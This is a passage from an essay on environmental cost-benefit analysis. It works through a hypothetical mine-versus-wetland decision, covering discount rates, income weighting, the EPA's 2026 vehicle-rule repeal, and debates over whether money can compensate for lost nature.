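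The British Treasury used the Ramsey rule to set the discount rate it adopted in 2003. It took 1.5 per cent for *δ* (mostly an allowance for catastrophes), 1 for *η* and 2 per cent for *g*, which gives a rate of 3.5 per cent. The rate falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away, and the same billion dollars has a present value of about 51 million.

The steps are there because the right rate is uncertain. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, pointed out in 1998 that an analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the present values, not the rates. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely, the damage is worth 127 million on average, the same as at a single rate of about 2.1 per cent. The average of the two rates, 3.45 per cent, gives only 34 million. Over longer periods the lower rate has even more influence on the average present value. This is a good argument when the uncertainty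 is about facts such as growth. Someone who uses it to find a middle position between Stern's ethics and Nordhaus's makes a further value judgement, that the two deserve equal weight.

People often assume that a low discount rate favours the environment. For the mine, leaving CO2 aside, the effect is less simple.

| Discount rate | Full mine's gain after building costs (million dollars) | Loss of wetland (million dollars) | Total before CO2 (million dollars, rounded) |
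|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1,585 | 364 | 1,221 |
| 3% | 2,463 | 667 | 1,797 |
| 1.4% | 3,202 | 1,429 | 1,773 |

A lower rate nearly quadruples the wetland's value, but it also doubles the mine's gain, because the company pays to build now and earns for 20 years. The total hardly changes between rates of 3 and 1.4 per cent.

The discount rate matters much more through the price of carbon. Using the same climate science, the EPA's 2023 models give $120 a tonne at a starting rate of 2.5 per cent and $190 at 2 per cent. If an analyst discounts everything else at the same rate, and ignores the rate's slow decline, the small mine is the best option at 2.5 per cent, with a net benefit of $431 million. At 2 per cent the small mine loses $110 million and the full mine loses more, so the best option is no mine.

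### Weighting gains and losses by income

Because *η* makes a dollar worth less to richer people now as well as in the future, an analyst can also use it to weight gains and losses by income. If the losers from a policy have a third of the winners' income, each dollar they lose counts as much as 3^*η* dollars gained by the winners.

Suppose this is true of the mine. The million households that would each pay 20 dollars a year to keep the wetland earn a third as much as the people who would profit. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, without CO2, the totals in millions of dollars are:

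| *η* | Weight on the losers' dollars | Full mine | Small mine | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,797 | 1,278 | Full mine |
| 1 | 3 | 463 | 878 | Small mine |
| 1.4 | 4.7 | −640 | 547 | Small mine |
| 2 | 9 | −3,537 | −322 | No mine |

Nothing physical differs between these rows. The weights correct for the fact that a household with little money can't offer much of it, however strongly it feels about the marsh. (The table measures everything in the winners' dollars. Using the losers' dollars would divide both totals in a row by the same number and leave the best option as it was.)

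Governments have been hesitant about such weights. The 2023 White House handbook allowed agencies to use them and suggested an *η* of 1.4, but the 2003 edition calls only for a description of who gains and who loses. The British Treasury's guidance has offered weights with an *η* of 1.3, although its discount rate uses an *η* of 1. The EPA does not weight dollars by income, but it uses one value of a statistical life for everybody, even though rich people pay more for safety. It has therefore already stopped relying on plain willingness to pay when valuing the benefit for which unequal prices would be hardest to defend.

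An analyst who discounts with an *η* of 2 but adds up today's dollars without weights assumes that rich people in 2126 will need a dollar less than we do, but that rich people today need it as much as poor people do. This combination needs a reason, and economists usually say that governments can help the poor through taxes.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the argument in general form in 1994. Any rule that moves money from rich to poor, whether an income tax or a refusal to license mines, weakens the incentive to become rich. But refusing the mine also loses what the mine would have produced. If the ministry refuses it, the winners give up 2,463 million dollars and the wetland's supporters keep something they value at 667 million. If the ministry licenses the mine and the government taxes the winners to give the supporters 1,000 million, the winners are 1,463 million better off and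 the supporters 333 million better off. Even if the government lost a third of the tax to administration and weaker incentives, the supporters would be no worse off than under a refusal.

Arnold Harberger, a Chicago economist, had earlier warned that putting large weights on poorer households' gains would allow very wasteful projects to pass. With a weight of 9, a scheme that took 8 dollars from a richer household to deliver 1 dollar to a poorer one would pass.

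These arguments are strong if the payment will happen. But the ministry that licenses mines usually doesn't set taxes, and parliaments rarely pass a new transfer to go with each licence. If nobody will pay the losers, the comparison with a mine plus a transfer is irrelevant, and the ministry must still choose between rows of the table. Leaving out the weights then means choosing the top row, an *η* of zero, which hardly any economist would defend as a description of what money is worth to people. So I expect the dispute over weights to come more often from different predictions about politics than from disagreement about fairness.

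### Leaving effects out of the total

An analyst can also change a conclusion by not putting a price on something. The US standards for greenhouse gases from new vehicles are a recent but complicated example. The EPA tightened them in 2024 and repealed them in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the agency's estimates, which cover 2027 to 2055 at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

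| EPA analysis | Change in emissions (million tonnes of CO2 or equivalent) | Net benefit (billion dollars) | Climate and health effects priced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 standards, cars and medium-duty vehicles | −7,200 | 2,000 | Yes |
| 2024 standards, heavy-duty vehicles | −1,025 | 280 | Yes |
| 2026 repeal | +8,300 | −180 to +920 | No |

The emissions in the last row almost exactly cancel out those in the first two. Yet the agency found a net benefit from adopting the standards and, in three of its four scenarios, a net benefit from repealing them.

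EPA publicly emphasised savings of more than 1.3 trillion dollars, mostly from cheaper vehicles, in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that lists no costs. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found almost 1.5 trillion dollars of costs in a table inside the rule, mainly for extra fuel, repairs and insurance. The difference is the loss of 180 billion dollars, which does not include harms such as heatwaves and asthma attacks. Assuming cheaper fuel turned the loss into a gain of 250 billion. Counting only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel raised the gain to almost 800 billion, and the most favourable scenario reached 920 billion.

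$920 billion spread over 8.3 billion extra tonnes is about $111 a tonne. The EPA's 2023 carbon prices start at $190 a tonne, so they would probably have turned even that scenario into a loss.

The two sets of estimates differ in too many ways for the missing prices to explain the whole change. Between 2024 and 2026, Congress ended tax credits for electric vehicles. The EPA lowered the fuel prices it assumed, expected fewer drivers to accept electric vehicles, dropped a Californian truck rule from its scenarios and updated its estimate of what particle filters cost. The 2024 figures are also in 2022 dollars, while the 2026 figures are in 2024 dollars. Some of these changes were routine updates that any administration would have had to make.

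Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) comes closer to isolating one choice. Economists at this Washington research institute modelled the repeal for cars and other light vehicles only, with the tax credits already gone. They found that consumers would lose 170 billion dollars, because more expensive fuel outweighed cheaper cars, and that manufacturers would gain 864 billion. With the same fuel prices, drivers and cars, the repeal produces a net gain of about 690 billion dollars if climate damage is excluded and a net loss of about 710 billion if 1.4 trillion dollars of climate damage is included.

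Those figures leave out the harm from dirtier air. The overview page of Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* project puts that harm at about 780 billion dollars for vehicles and power plants together. It also puts the loss from the vehicle repeal at more than 800 billion dollars, so the 710 billion figure is best treated as approximate.

### False precision

A month before the repeal, in a rule on gas turbines for power stations, the EPA had explained why it was reluctant to put a dollar value on health benefits. Its 2024 proposal for that rule had estimated those benefits at up to 670 million dollars, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule gave no figure. The agency complained of false precision, objected to single estimates for fine particles and ozone, and promised to go on counting tonnes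 of pollution until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to price the effects again. It used similar reasoning about climate damage in the vehicle repeal, arguing that the warming from one rule would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

Hubbell and Krupnick, writing for Resources for the Future, answer that the agency's earlier analyses already gave the public the ranges that the EPA now says were missing. The EPA's software produces a range for both the number of illnesses and their money value, and the agency used to publish separate results from two health studies for deaths from fine particles.

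The agency also doubted that cleaning up air that already meets national standards does any good. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standards reflect a policy decision about safety, and that particles can still do harm below them. Expert panels have repeatedly supported a straight-line relationship between particles and deaths, with no safe threshold, and some newer studies find that each extra microgram does more harm in clean air than in dirty air. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that there is less evidence at the lowest concentrations.

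The EPA objected to counting cleaner air as a benefit of rules aimed at other pollutants. This seems inconsistent with the vehicle repeal, where the agency priced traffic congestion and noise, which are also side effects.

The agency has a point that a precise-looking total can mislead, and a reader who sees 670 million dollars may well forget the words "up to". But that is a reason to print the range rather than omit the figure, since a benefit without a figure counts as zero in the total. *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the agency refused most of what environmental groups requested when they petitioned it to reconsider the turbine rule, which stays in force.

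### The legal ground for the repeal

Correcting the vehicle analysis would not by itself restore the standards, because the EPA did not base the repeal on it. The standards depended on the agency's 2009 endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. EPA (2026) withdrew the finding, arguing that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate. It also argued that such standards would be futile because they could not materially affect warming.

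Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) object in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard, that this second ground is a scientific conclusion presented as a legal one. The ground is also a judgement about how to treat small shares of a large harm. American vehicles produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005. If that share is too small to matter, the same reasoning would excuse the emissions of almost every country.

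Health groups, cities and about two dozen states have challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April 2026, several challengers asked the court to postpone the main arguments until the EPA had answered requests to reconsider, according to filings in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the court had not reached a final decision by early December.

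### Which of these disputes evidence could settle

Most of these disputes mix facts with values, and it helps to ask what people would still disagree about if they had all the evidence they wanted.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Future growth (*g*) | Better forecasts | Nothing |
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | The chance that humanity dies out | Whether later lives count for less |
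| The value of a dollar to rich and poor (*η*) | How people insure, save and vote on taxes | Whether those choices should bind a government |
| Income weights or taxes | Whether governments do compensate losers | How much the losers' poverty matters if they don't |
| Fuel savings | What drivers dislike about efficient cars | Whether to go by drivers' choices or by the money they would save |
| Harm from fine particles | Health studies in clean air | How sure to be before pricing a harm |

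Evidence is relevant even to the choice of *δ*. A person who thinks all lives count equally can still defend a positive *δ* by pointing to the risk of extinction. But to reach 1.5 per cent that way, they would have to believe that humanity has more than a three-in-four chance of dying out within a century. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower has to defend the rest of the 1.5 per cent as a preference for people who live sooner.

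In 2019, Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated *η* at about 1.5 from British evidence that included the income tax, which takes a larger share from the rich. Their estimate is useful to a minister who wants to be consistent with existing policy, but less so to one who thinks existing taxes are too harsh or too lenient, because it partly reflects what earlier governments thought was fair.

The argument about fuel also involves a value judgement. The EPA assumed that drivers' dislike of efficient and electric cars cancels out 665 billion dollars of later fuel savings. Resources for the Future estimated the dislike at 114 billion dollars. Better studies of car buyers could close most of that gap. But if a buyer ignores fuel costs in the showroom and regrets it at the pump, an analyst would still have to decide whether to respect the choice or the regret.

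What the Clean Air Act permits is a separate legal question. A court will settle it by authority, and its ruling will bind even people who think the judges misread the law.

The estimate of 1.4 trillion dollars in climate damage depends partly on value judgements, because the price of carbon depends on the discount rate. Using Nordhaus's *δ* and *η* would give a much lower figure than using Stern's. Their disagreement doesn't justify leaving climate damage out of the calculation, since both men arrived at a positive carbon price using their own discount rates.

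## Whether money can make up for the loss of nature

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the price of climate damage, but both assumed that it could be priced. Many people who want to keep a wetland would reject that assumption, because they believe money can't make up for losing it.

Compensating people for a loss means giving them enough of something else that they consider themselves no worse off. People who say that money can't compensate for the loss of a wetland may mean that nothing could replace it, that nobody should put a price on it, or that no sum would be enough. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A widow can't replace her husband's letters, for example, but might sell them to pay for an operation. Most people think votes shouldn't have a price, though some voters would accept 100 dollars for theirs.

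James Griffin warned against treating irreplaceability as proof that two things can't be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate, but may still miss the chocolate after choosing the vanilla.

Compensation also needs a recipient. *Contrasting Values in the Sustainability Debate* (Fanning, 2016) explains that some environmentalists believe ecosystems and other species matter whether or not people get anything from them. If they are right, a government could compensate everyone who cared about the wetland without making up for the loss to the marsh birds.

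### Replacing nature with other kinds of capital

Economists usually treat the claim that nothing can replace nature as a question about capital, meaning any stock that yields something useful over time. In *Use and Abuse of the 'Natural Capital' Concept* (Daly 2014), the ecological economist Herman Daly traced the word to heads of cattle. The herd is the capital, and farmers can live off its yearly increase. Forests, fish and wetlands are natural capital in the same sense, whether or not they have a price.

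Weak sustainability is the rule that the total value of all capital must not fall. Under this rule, a country may use up its ore and drain its marshes if it builds enough machines, schools and laboratories in their place. In 1977 John Hartwick showed that, under favourable assumptions, a country can keep its consumption from falling by investing all the profit from its non-renewable resources. A government that licensed the full mine would therefore have to invest the profit from the ore, plus another 667 million dollars to cover the lost wetland.

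Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, defended this way of thinking in his lecture *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (Solow 1992). He argued that we owe later generations a general capacity to produce well-being, and that we value most resources "for what they do, not for what they are". But he made an exception for unique assets such as Yosemite, which he thought could sensibly be preserved for their own sake. The wetland's supporters could accept his argument and ask the government to treat the wetland as another exception.

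Strong sustainability is the rule that natural capital must not fall, however much other capital a country builds. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, distinguish two versions. The first protects the total amount of natural capital. Costanza and Daly (1992), in *Natural Capital and Sustainable Development*, proposed this version as a precaution, to be relaxed only when solid evidence shows that doing so is safe. The second protects critical natural capital, the parts of nature that nothing can replace or whose loss would be irreversible, extremely costly or unethical.

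Under the first version, the company could destroy the 1,000 hectares if it restored marsh of equal value elsewhere, which assumes that one marsh can replace another. Under the second, the ministry would have to find out what this marsh does. If it is one of many that store floodwater, it may not be critical. But if it is the only place where a species breeds, a new marsh without that species would not replace it.

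Dietz and Neumayer also separate four things nature does for people. It supplies raw materials, absorbs waste, gives pleasure and keeps the planet habitable. They think substitutes are often available for raw materials, sometimes for waste absorption and pleasant scenery, and almost certainly never for a stable climate or breathable air.

Daly's main argument for strong sustainability was that natural and man-made capital are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. More fishing boats don't bring in more fish once the sea is nearly empty. The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman, who had criticised both kinds of sustainability, replied in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability', Sir?* (Beckerman 1995). According to a summary from Washington State University, Daly had accused him of reading strong sustainability as a ban on using up any resource. An economist who defends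 substitution can accept the fishing example and point out that better nets or fish farms still let people eat as much fish when there are somewhat fewer in the wild. Daly's argument is much stronger for a sea with almost no fish left than for one that has lost a tenth of them.

Data have not resolved the dispute. *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) reviews studies of how far machines and labour can replace natural capital in production, and finds that most estimates fail careful statistical scrutiny. Dietz and Neumayer think nobody can refute either rule, because both depend on claims about the distant future. That seems too pessimistic about particular cases, since engineers can find out whether a reservoir would hold as much floodwater as the marsh, even if nobody can test how a future economy would manage without marshes.

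### The price of something hard to replace

The Dasgupta Review, which Partha Dasgupta wrote for the British Treasury in 2021, measures development by inclusive wealth. This is the sum of the amounts of each kind of capital, each multiplied by its shadow price, which is what one more unit would add to the well-being of present and future people. Total wealth can therefore rise while natural capital falls. Law in Action's *Natural Capital and Human Well-Being* quotes UN estimates that from 1992 to 2014 produced capital roughly doubled, human capital rose by 13 per cent and natural capital fell by nearly 40 per cent.

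The rule about total wealth can forbid the same losses as strong sustainability, even though it looks like weak sustainability, because shadow prices depend on how much of each thing is left. Mere Economics' *The fault is not in economics* (2021) explains that in Dasgupta's framework, the price of something with little or no substitute can become infinitely high, so that no amount of machinery could offset its loss.

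The right prices are hard to find. Dasgupta (2026), in *On Natural Capital*, writes that "no two people would ever agree on shadow prices", because their ethical views differ. But he thinks economics can narrow the disagreement. For example, a study of plans to clean the Ganges put the return at about 15 per cent a year, compared with roughly 5 per cent on American housing and shares. If those figures are right, India was investing too little in the river under almost any ethical view.

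Economists measure how easily people can replace one good with another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). A high *σ* means that extra market goods make up for lost nature fairly easily. In the standard model, the price of nature's services, measured in market goods, grows each year at the rate

(1/*σ*) × (*g*_C − *g*_E)

where *g*_C is the growth rate of market goods and *g*_E that of nature's services. If people get richer while the marshes stay the same size, each marsh becomes scarcer relative to everything else, and its price rises. It rises faster when substitution is harder.

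In this model, willingness to pay for nature rises by 1/*σ* per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, so researchers can estimate 1/*σ* from surveys. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) did so in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, using 735 pairs of incomes and payments from 396 studies. Their central estimate was 0.6, and their estimates for particular services ranged from about 0.4 for water purification to 0.9 for spiritual and religious values.

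Suppose incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the wetland, if left alone, would go on providing the same services. The loss starts at 20 million dollars a year and grows with the price of those services. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, its present value is 20/(0.03 − g) million dollars, where g is the annual growth rate of the price. The totals below are in millions of dollars and leave out CO2.

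| 1/*σ* | Yearly rise in the wetland's price | Loss of wetland under the full mine | Full mine | Small mine | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect substitutes) | 0% | 667 | 1,797 | 1,278 | Full mine |
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 1,111 | 1,352 | 1,145 | Full mine |
| 1 | 2% | 2,000 | 463 | 878 | Small mine |
| 2 | 4% | No finite value | – | – | No mine |

The calculation in earlier sections implicitly used the top row, as most governments do. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, recommend the third row as the default, a compromise between the surveys and expert judgements that go as high as 2. The Dutch government already assumes that the price of ecosystem services rises by 1 per cent a year. The 2023 study estimates an average rise of 1.7 per cent because many ecosystems are shrinking. At that rate, the wetland would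 be worth 1,538 million and the small mine would be narrowly ahead.

In the last row, the price grows faster than the discount rate reduces it, so the loss has no upper limit and would overtake the small mine's entire gain after about 130 years. This result depends on incomes continuing to grow at 2 per cent for a very long time. But it is hard to dispute that growth makes a future marsh worth more dollars, even as it makes each future dollar count for less, as Ramsey's formula implies. An analyst who includes only the effect on the dollar undervalues the marsh.

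### Refusing to set a price

Some people would object to the table even if every number in it were right. Raz's point about companionship and money gives them one reason. He thinks refusing to weigh the two has symbolic significance and depends on a social convention about what friendship or marriage involves. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because refusing to compare them is part of what makes the relationship what it is.

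Raz's account may well fit the U'wa's relationship to their sacred land. But Ruth Chang objects that it makes incommensurability depend on which conventions a person takes part in. The shareholders of an oil company don't share the U'wa's convention, and a ministry has to decide for everyone, whether they share it or not. Raz's account gives the ministry a good reason not to offer the U'wa money, since the offer itself would be an insult, but it doesn't settle how much other people should give up to protect the land.

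Economists usually give a practical answer to Raz. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues accept that pricing ecosystems raises philosophical problems, but share the EPA's worry that ecosystems without a price are often treated as worth nothing. A ministry can use a price to decide how much to spend on protecting a marsh without implying that the marsh is for sale.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend, and each attitude calls for different behaviour. She thinks there is often no good reason to rank such goods overall, and that a ranking with no practical purpose is neither true nor false. Ranking every work of art would be pointless, for example, and we may as well choose what to do on a free Sunday by whim. Her hardest case is someone who can save their dying mother only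 by giving up a friendship. Anderson says this person should ask what they owe to their mother and their friend rather than which relationship is worth more.

Chang replies that we sometimes do have to compare works of art, that few important choices resemble a free Sunday, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a property. A ministry deciding on a licence application has a practical reason to compare. Anderson's point about obligations is harder to answer. If a treaty guarantees the land to the people who live there, the ministry should ask what it owes them before it adds up anyone's gains. Fanning similarly argues that if ecosystems had rights like those of people, officials would ask whether a policy violated those rights. But a government can also owe jobs to a poor region, and when its obligations conflict, it has to decide which matters more.

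In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguished what people want for themselves as consumers from what they, as citizens, think their country should do. He asked students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to camp there and many would have enjoyed the skiing, but they overwhelmingly opposed the resort. Sagoff argued that cost-benefit analysis wrongly counts such judgements as consumer wants. A juror might pay 1,000 dollars to see an innocent defendant go free, but no court would count that money as a reason to acquit.

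Economists reply that willingness to pay can reflect any motive, including public-spirited ones, and that the students gave up nothing by opposing the resort. A citizen who wants to protect a valley should also care what the country gives up to do it. In 1993 a panel of experts advising the US government on surveys of willingness to pay recommended asking people how they would vote in a referendum on a policy with a stated cost. This treats respondents as citizens and still makes them consider the price.

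It doesn't fully answer Sagoff, because a judgement that the mine is wrong is not a benefit to the person who makes it. If half of each household's 20 dollars expresses such a judgement and an analyst leaves that half out, the wetland's value falls from 667 million to 333 million dollars and the mine looks better. People who accept Sagoff's argument therefore need the ministry to consider those judgements in some other way, such as through a vote or a public inquiry.

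### What people say in surveys

Some respondents refuse to name an amount, or answer zero although they care about the wetland. Researchers call these protest answers and identify them by asking people to explain their responses. A 2010 review by Jürgen Meyerhoff and Ulf Liebe found that protest answers made up a little under a fifth of all answers on average. One typical explanation is that nature should have no price. The other typical explanations, that the polluter should pay or that the government would waste the money, are not about the value of nature.

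Analysts usually drop protest answers, which amounts to assuming that these households value the wetland as much as everyone else does. If a fifth of the million households protested and the analyst counted their answers as zero, the total would fall from 20 to 16 million dollars a year. Neither treatment reflects the view that no sum would be enough to make up for losing the wetland. A question about willingness to pay can't detect that view, because even someone who would refuse a billion dollars for the wetland can't offer more than they have to save it.

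Asking people the least they would accept for losing part of nature can show whether they think money could make up for the loss. It also produces much higher figures than asking what they would pay to prevent it. In 1974 Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown reported that American duck hunters would pay an average of 247 dollars to keep their hunting but would want 1,044 dollars to give it up. In 2002 John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies of such gaps and found that, on average, people asked for about seven times what they would pay. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and ten for public goods such as clean air.

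Bargaining partly explains why people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, since anyone who expects to negotiate will start high. It can't easily explain the whole gap, because in some experiments with real money, where exaggerating gains nothing, people still ask about twice as much for a coffee mug as others will pay. People may feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that a lack of good substitutes also widens the gap, which would explain why it is wider for clean air than for mugs.

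A more damaging finding is that people may offer about the same amount of money however much nature it would save. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed people in shopping malls about birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Three groups were told that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, according to *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the last. The essay also describes a similar experiment in which people in four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one.

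If households would pay $20 a year to save 300 hectares and no more to save 1,000, the small mine reduces the wetland's value as much as the full one. The small mine's total before counting CO2 then drops from $1,278 million to $811 million, and it is not the best option at any carbon price. The full mine is best up to about $121 a tonne, above which it is best to build no mine.

Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. At the time, the company expected the authorities to use such surveys to calculate what it owed. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the team chose its questions without guidance from Exxon, but William Desvousges recalled that the team had responded to a list of research ideas from the company. Desvousges also said he had expected the survey to pass the test and that the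 result surprised him.

The questionnaires may have contributed to the result. They told respondents that the birds were much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent of the population, and people may reasonably have taken all three to mean a small number. A reader commenting on *Scope Insensitivity* at LessWrong suggests another explanation, that people have limited budgets and so can't multiply their payment by the number of birds. That would explain why nobody offered 8,000 dollars, but it is a less convincing explanation of why people would pay only 8 dollars more for 198,000 more birds.

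### How good surveys can be

Defenders of surveys point out that the bird study was one test among many. Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists more than 30 tests with independent samples, most of which found that people would pay more for a larger benefit. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, researchers working for the US government ran a much more careful survey. They reported in 2017 that households would pay an average of $136 to prevent one set of injuries to wildlife and coasts, and $153 to prevent a larger set.

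In his foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle added that people face a harder task in these tests than in markets. Shoppers see the small and large packets side by side, but each respondent sees only one number of birds. In choice experiments, researchers show respondents several options at different prices, and the answers vary more with the amount of nature saved. Some evidence suggests that respondents in these experiments also overstate what they would pay by a larger margin.

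Boyle also cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35 per cent. Correcting the wetland survey for this would cut the loss from 667 to 494 million dollars, a smaller change than moving down one row of the substitution table. If overstatement were the only problem, surveys would be no worse than many other inputs to the calculation.

But checking that answers increase with scope is only a minimum test. Nobody knows whether the larger set of injuries from Deepwater Horizon should have been worth 12 per cent more or 50 per cent more. Recent surveys don't always pass even the minimum test. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic, and their basic analysis gave an ambiguous result. I would trust a careful survey to show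 that a million households care about a marsh and roughly how much they would pay to keep it, but not to show how that amount would differ between 300 hectares and 1,000.

### Why people refuse

People could refuse to name a price for a wetland because of something fundamental about its value, because they are bargaining, or because the survey question is badly designed. These explanations predict different behaviour. People who object to a tax should answer once the survey proposes another way to pay, and people who are bargaining should accept a high enough offer.

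Two Swiss economists, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, observed refusals that fit neither pattern. In 1993 they interviewed residents of a village that the government was considering as a site for nuclear waste. About 51 per cent said they would accept the site. When the interviewers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to about 25 per cent. When they raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

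If the residents had been bargaining, they would not have accepted the site for nothing and then refused it when offered money. They may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, although the economists found little evidence of this. More likely, the offer turned a civic duty into a sale. This supports one of Raz and Sagoff's points, that a price can change what people think they are being asked to do. It doesn't support the claim that no compensation could make up for the loss, because half the village had been willing to bear it without any.

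### Small losses and large ones

People who say that no sum could compensate them for a loss of nature accept such losses all the time. They drive on roads that cross former marshes, fly to warm beaches and vote for new schools on meadows. If every loss of nature outweighed any amount of income, they would have to regard most of these choices as serious mistakes, and very few do.

People who hold that money cannot make up for the loss of nature could reply that they did not choose to have a road built, or that they accepted the loss of a meadow for the sake of children and not for money. The first reply has some force, but people do choose many such losses, for example when they take a flight. The second doesn't help much, since money can also benefit children, as when a government spends a mine's revenue on schools. A better reply is that their claim was only ever about large losses.

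That reply is consistent even in an economist's model. Take a person for whom *σ* is 0.5, which matches the highest expert judgement of 2 for 1/*σ*, and who gives nature and income equal weight. If *C* is their income and *E* the amount of nature, both as a share of today's level, their well-being is

*U* = 2/(1/*C* + 1/*E*)

Today *C* and *E* are both 1. If half of nature disappears, 1/*E* rises from 1 to 2, so 1/*C* would have to fall to zero to keep *U* the same, which no finite income can achieve.

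| Share of nature lost | Most they would pay to prevent it (share of income) | Least they would accept for it (share of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 200% |
| 50% | 50% | No sum is enough |

This person will accept a little money for a small loss of nature, and asks for only slightly more than they would pay to avoid it. No amount of money would compensate them for losing half of nature, but you couldn't tell this from their small trades. If they gave nature a tenth of the weight they give income, this limit would come at a loss of 91 per cent instead of 50.

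A partial loss of nature can be impossible to make up for with money only if *σ* is below 1. The survey estimate of 0.6 for 1/*σ* implies a *σ* of about 1.7, at which enough money could compensate people even for losing all of nature. This is only weak evidence against the claim that no sum would be enough, because the surveys asked about modest changes in a world that still has plenty of nature, and the answers are a poor guide to how people would value the last nature reserve.

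The mine's 1,000 hectares are a small share of the world's wetlands but possibly a large share of one country's. If the country has a million hectares left, people who already accept roads and schools on drained marsh will find it hard to argue that no sum could make up for losing a thousandth of the total. If it has 2,000, they can consistently argue that no sum could make up for losing half. A ministry that considers each application separately could miss the point at which money can no longer make up for the loss, because each mine takes only a little of what remains.

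## Choosing without a common measure

A ministry that can't settle on a price for the wetland still has to answer the company. It can rule some options out, report every effect in its own units, replace prices with scores, or ask a group of citizens to decide. Martinez-Alier and colleagues, who think environmental decisions allow only weak comparability, favour such methods over relying on money alone. All the methods still need a value judgement, but they differ in who makes it and how easily others can see it.

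### Fixed limits

Eliminating dominated options requires the least from the ministry, which only has to agree on a list of objectives, but it rules out just the badly sited mine.

A fixed limit can shorten the list further. Suppose the country has 2,000 hectares of wetland left and parliament rules that at least 1,500 must survive. The limit would rule out the full mine but allow the small one. Officials would also count every later loss against the same 500 hectares, so a series of small projects could no longer use up the marshes unnoticed.

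Somebody has to choose the 1,500-hectare limit. Ecologists might find that the marsh birds have a 5 per cent chance of dying out if 1,500 hectares remain and a 20 per cent chance if 1,000 do, but parliament would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The limit also implies a price, since ruling out the full mine but not the small one means acting as if a hectare were worth at least $2.3 million, leaving aside CO2 and discounting. But the limit puts no value on the 300 hectares under the small mine, so it can't help the ministry choose between the small mine and no mine.

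Global limits are harder to apply to a single project. The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes planetary boundaries as scientifically identified limits within which humanity can operate safely. The full mine would add about 0.002 per cent to the world's yearly CO2 emissions, so whether it fits within a boundary depends on how countries share out what the world can still emit. A poor country might claim a larger share because it has emitted little so far, but we can't use a climate model to decide whether it deserves one.

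### The UN's dashboard

A dashboard is a set of indicators that statisticians publish side by side without adding them up. *Counting What Counts*, which the High-Level Expert Group presented to governments in May 2026, sets out a dashboard of 31 indicators that countries may soon place beside GDP. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover people's current well-being, six cover equity, and six cover what a country passes on to the future. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments already report on.

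The full mine would probably raise household income and greenhouse gas emissions, while the biodiversity index and the stock of environmental assets would fall. Of these indicators, the stock of environmental assets is the most relevant to a wetland, but it is one of the hardest to measure because many statistical offices don't yet have the expertise.

Governments had asked for a limited number of indicators, and the expert group thought a dashboard was the best way to show where a country was doing well or badly. The experts also wanted to prevent a "sustainability mirage", in which growing wealth of other kinds hides the loss of nature. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, explains how this can happen even when accountants put a price on nature. If a country drains half its marshes and the price of a hectare doubles because marsh has become scarce, the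 recorded value of its marshes stays the same. Accountants can avoid this mistake by using the same prices in both years, or by counting hectares, which requires no prices.

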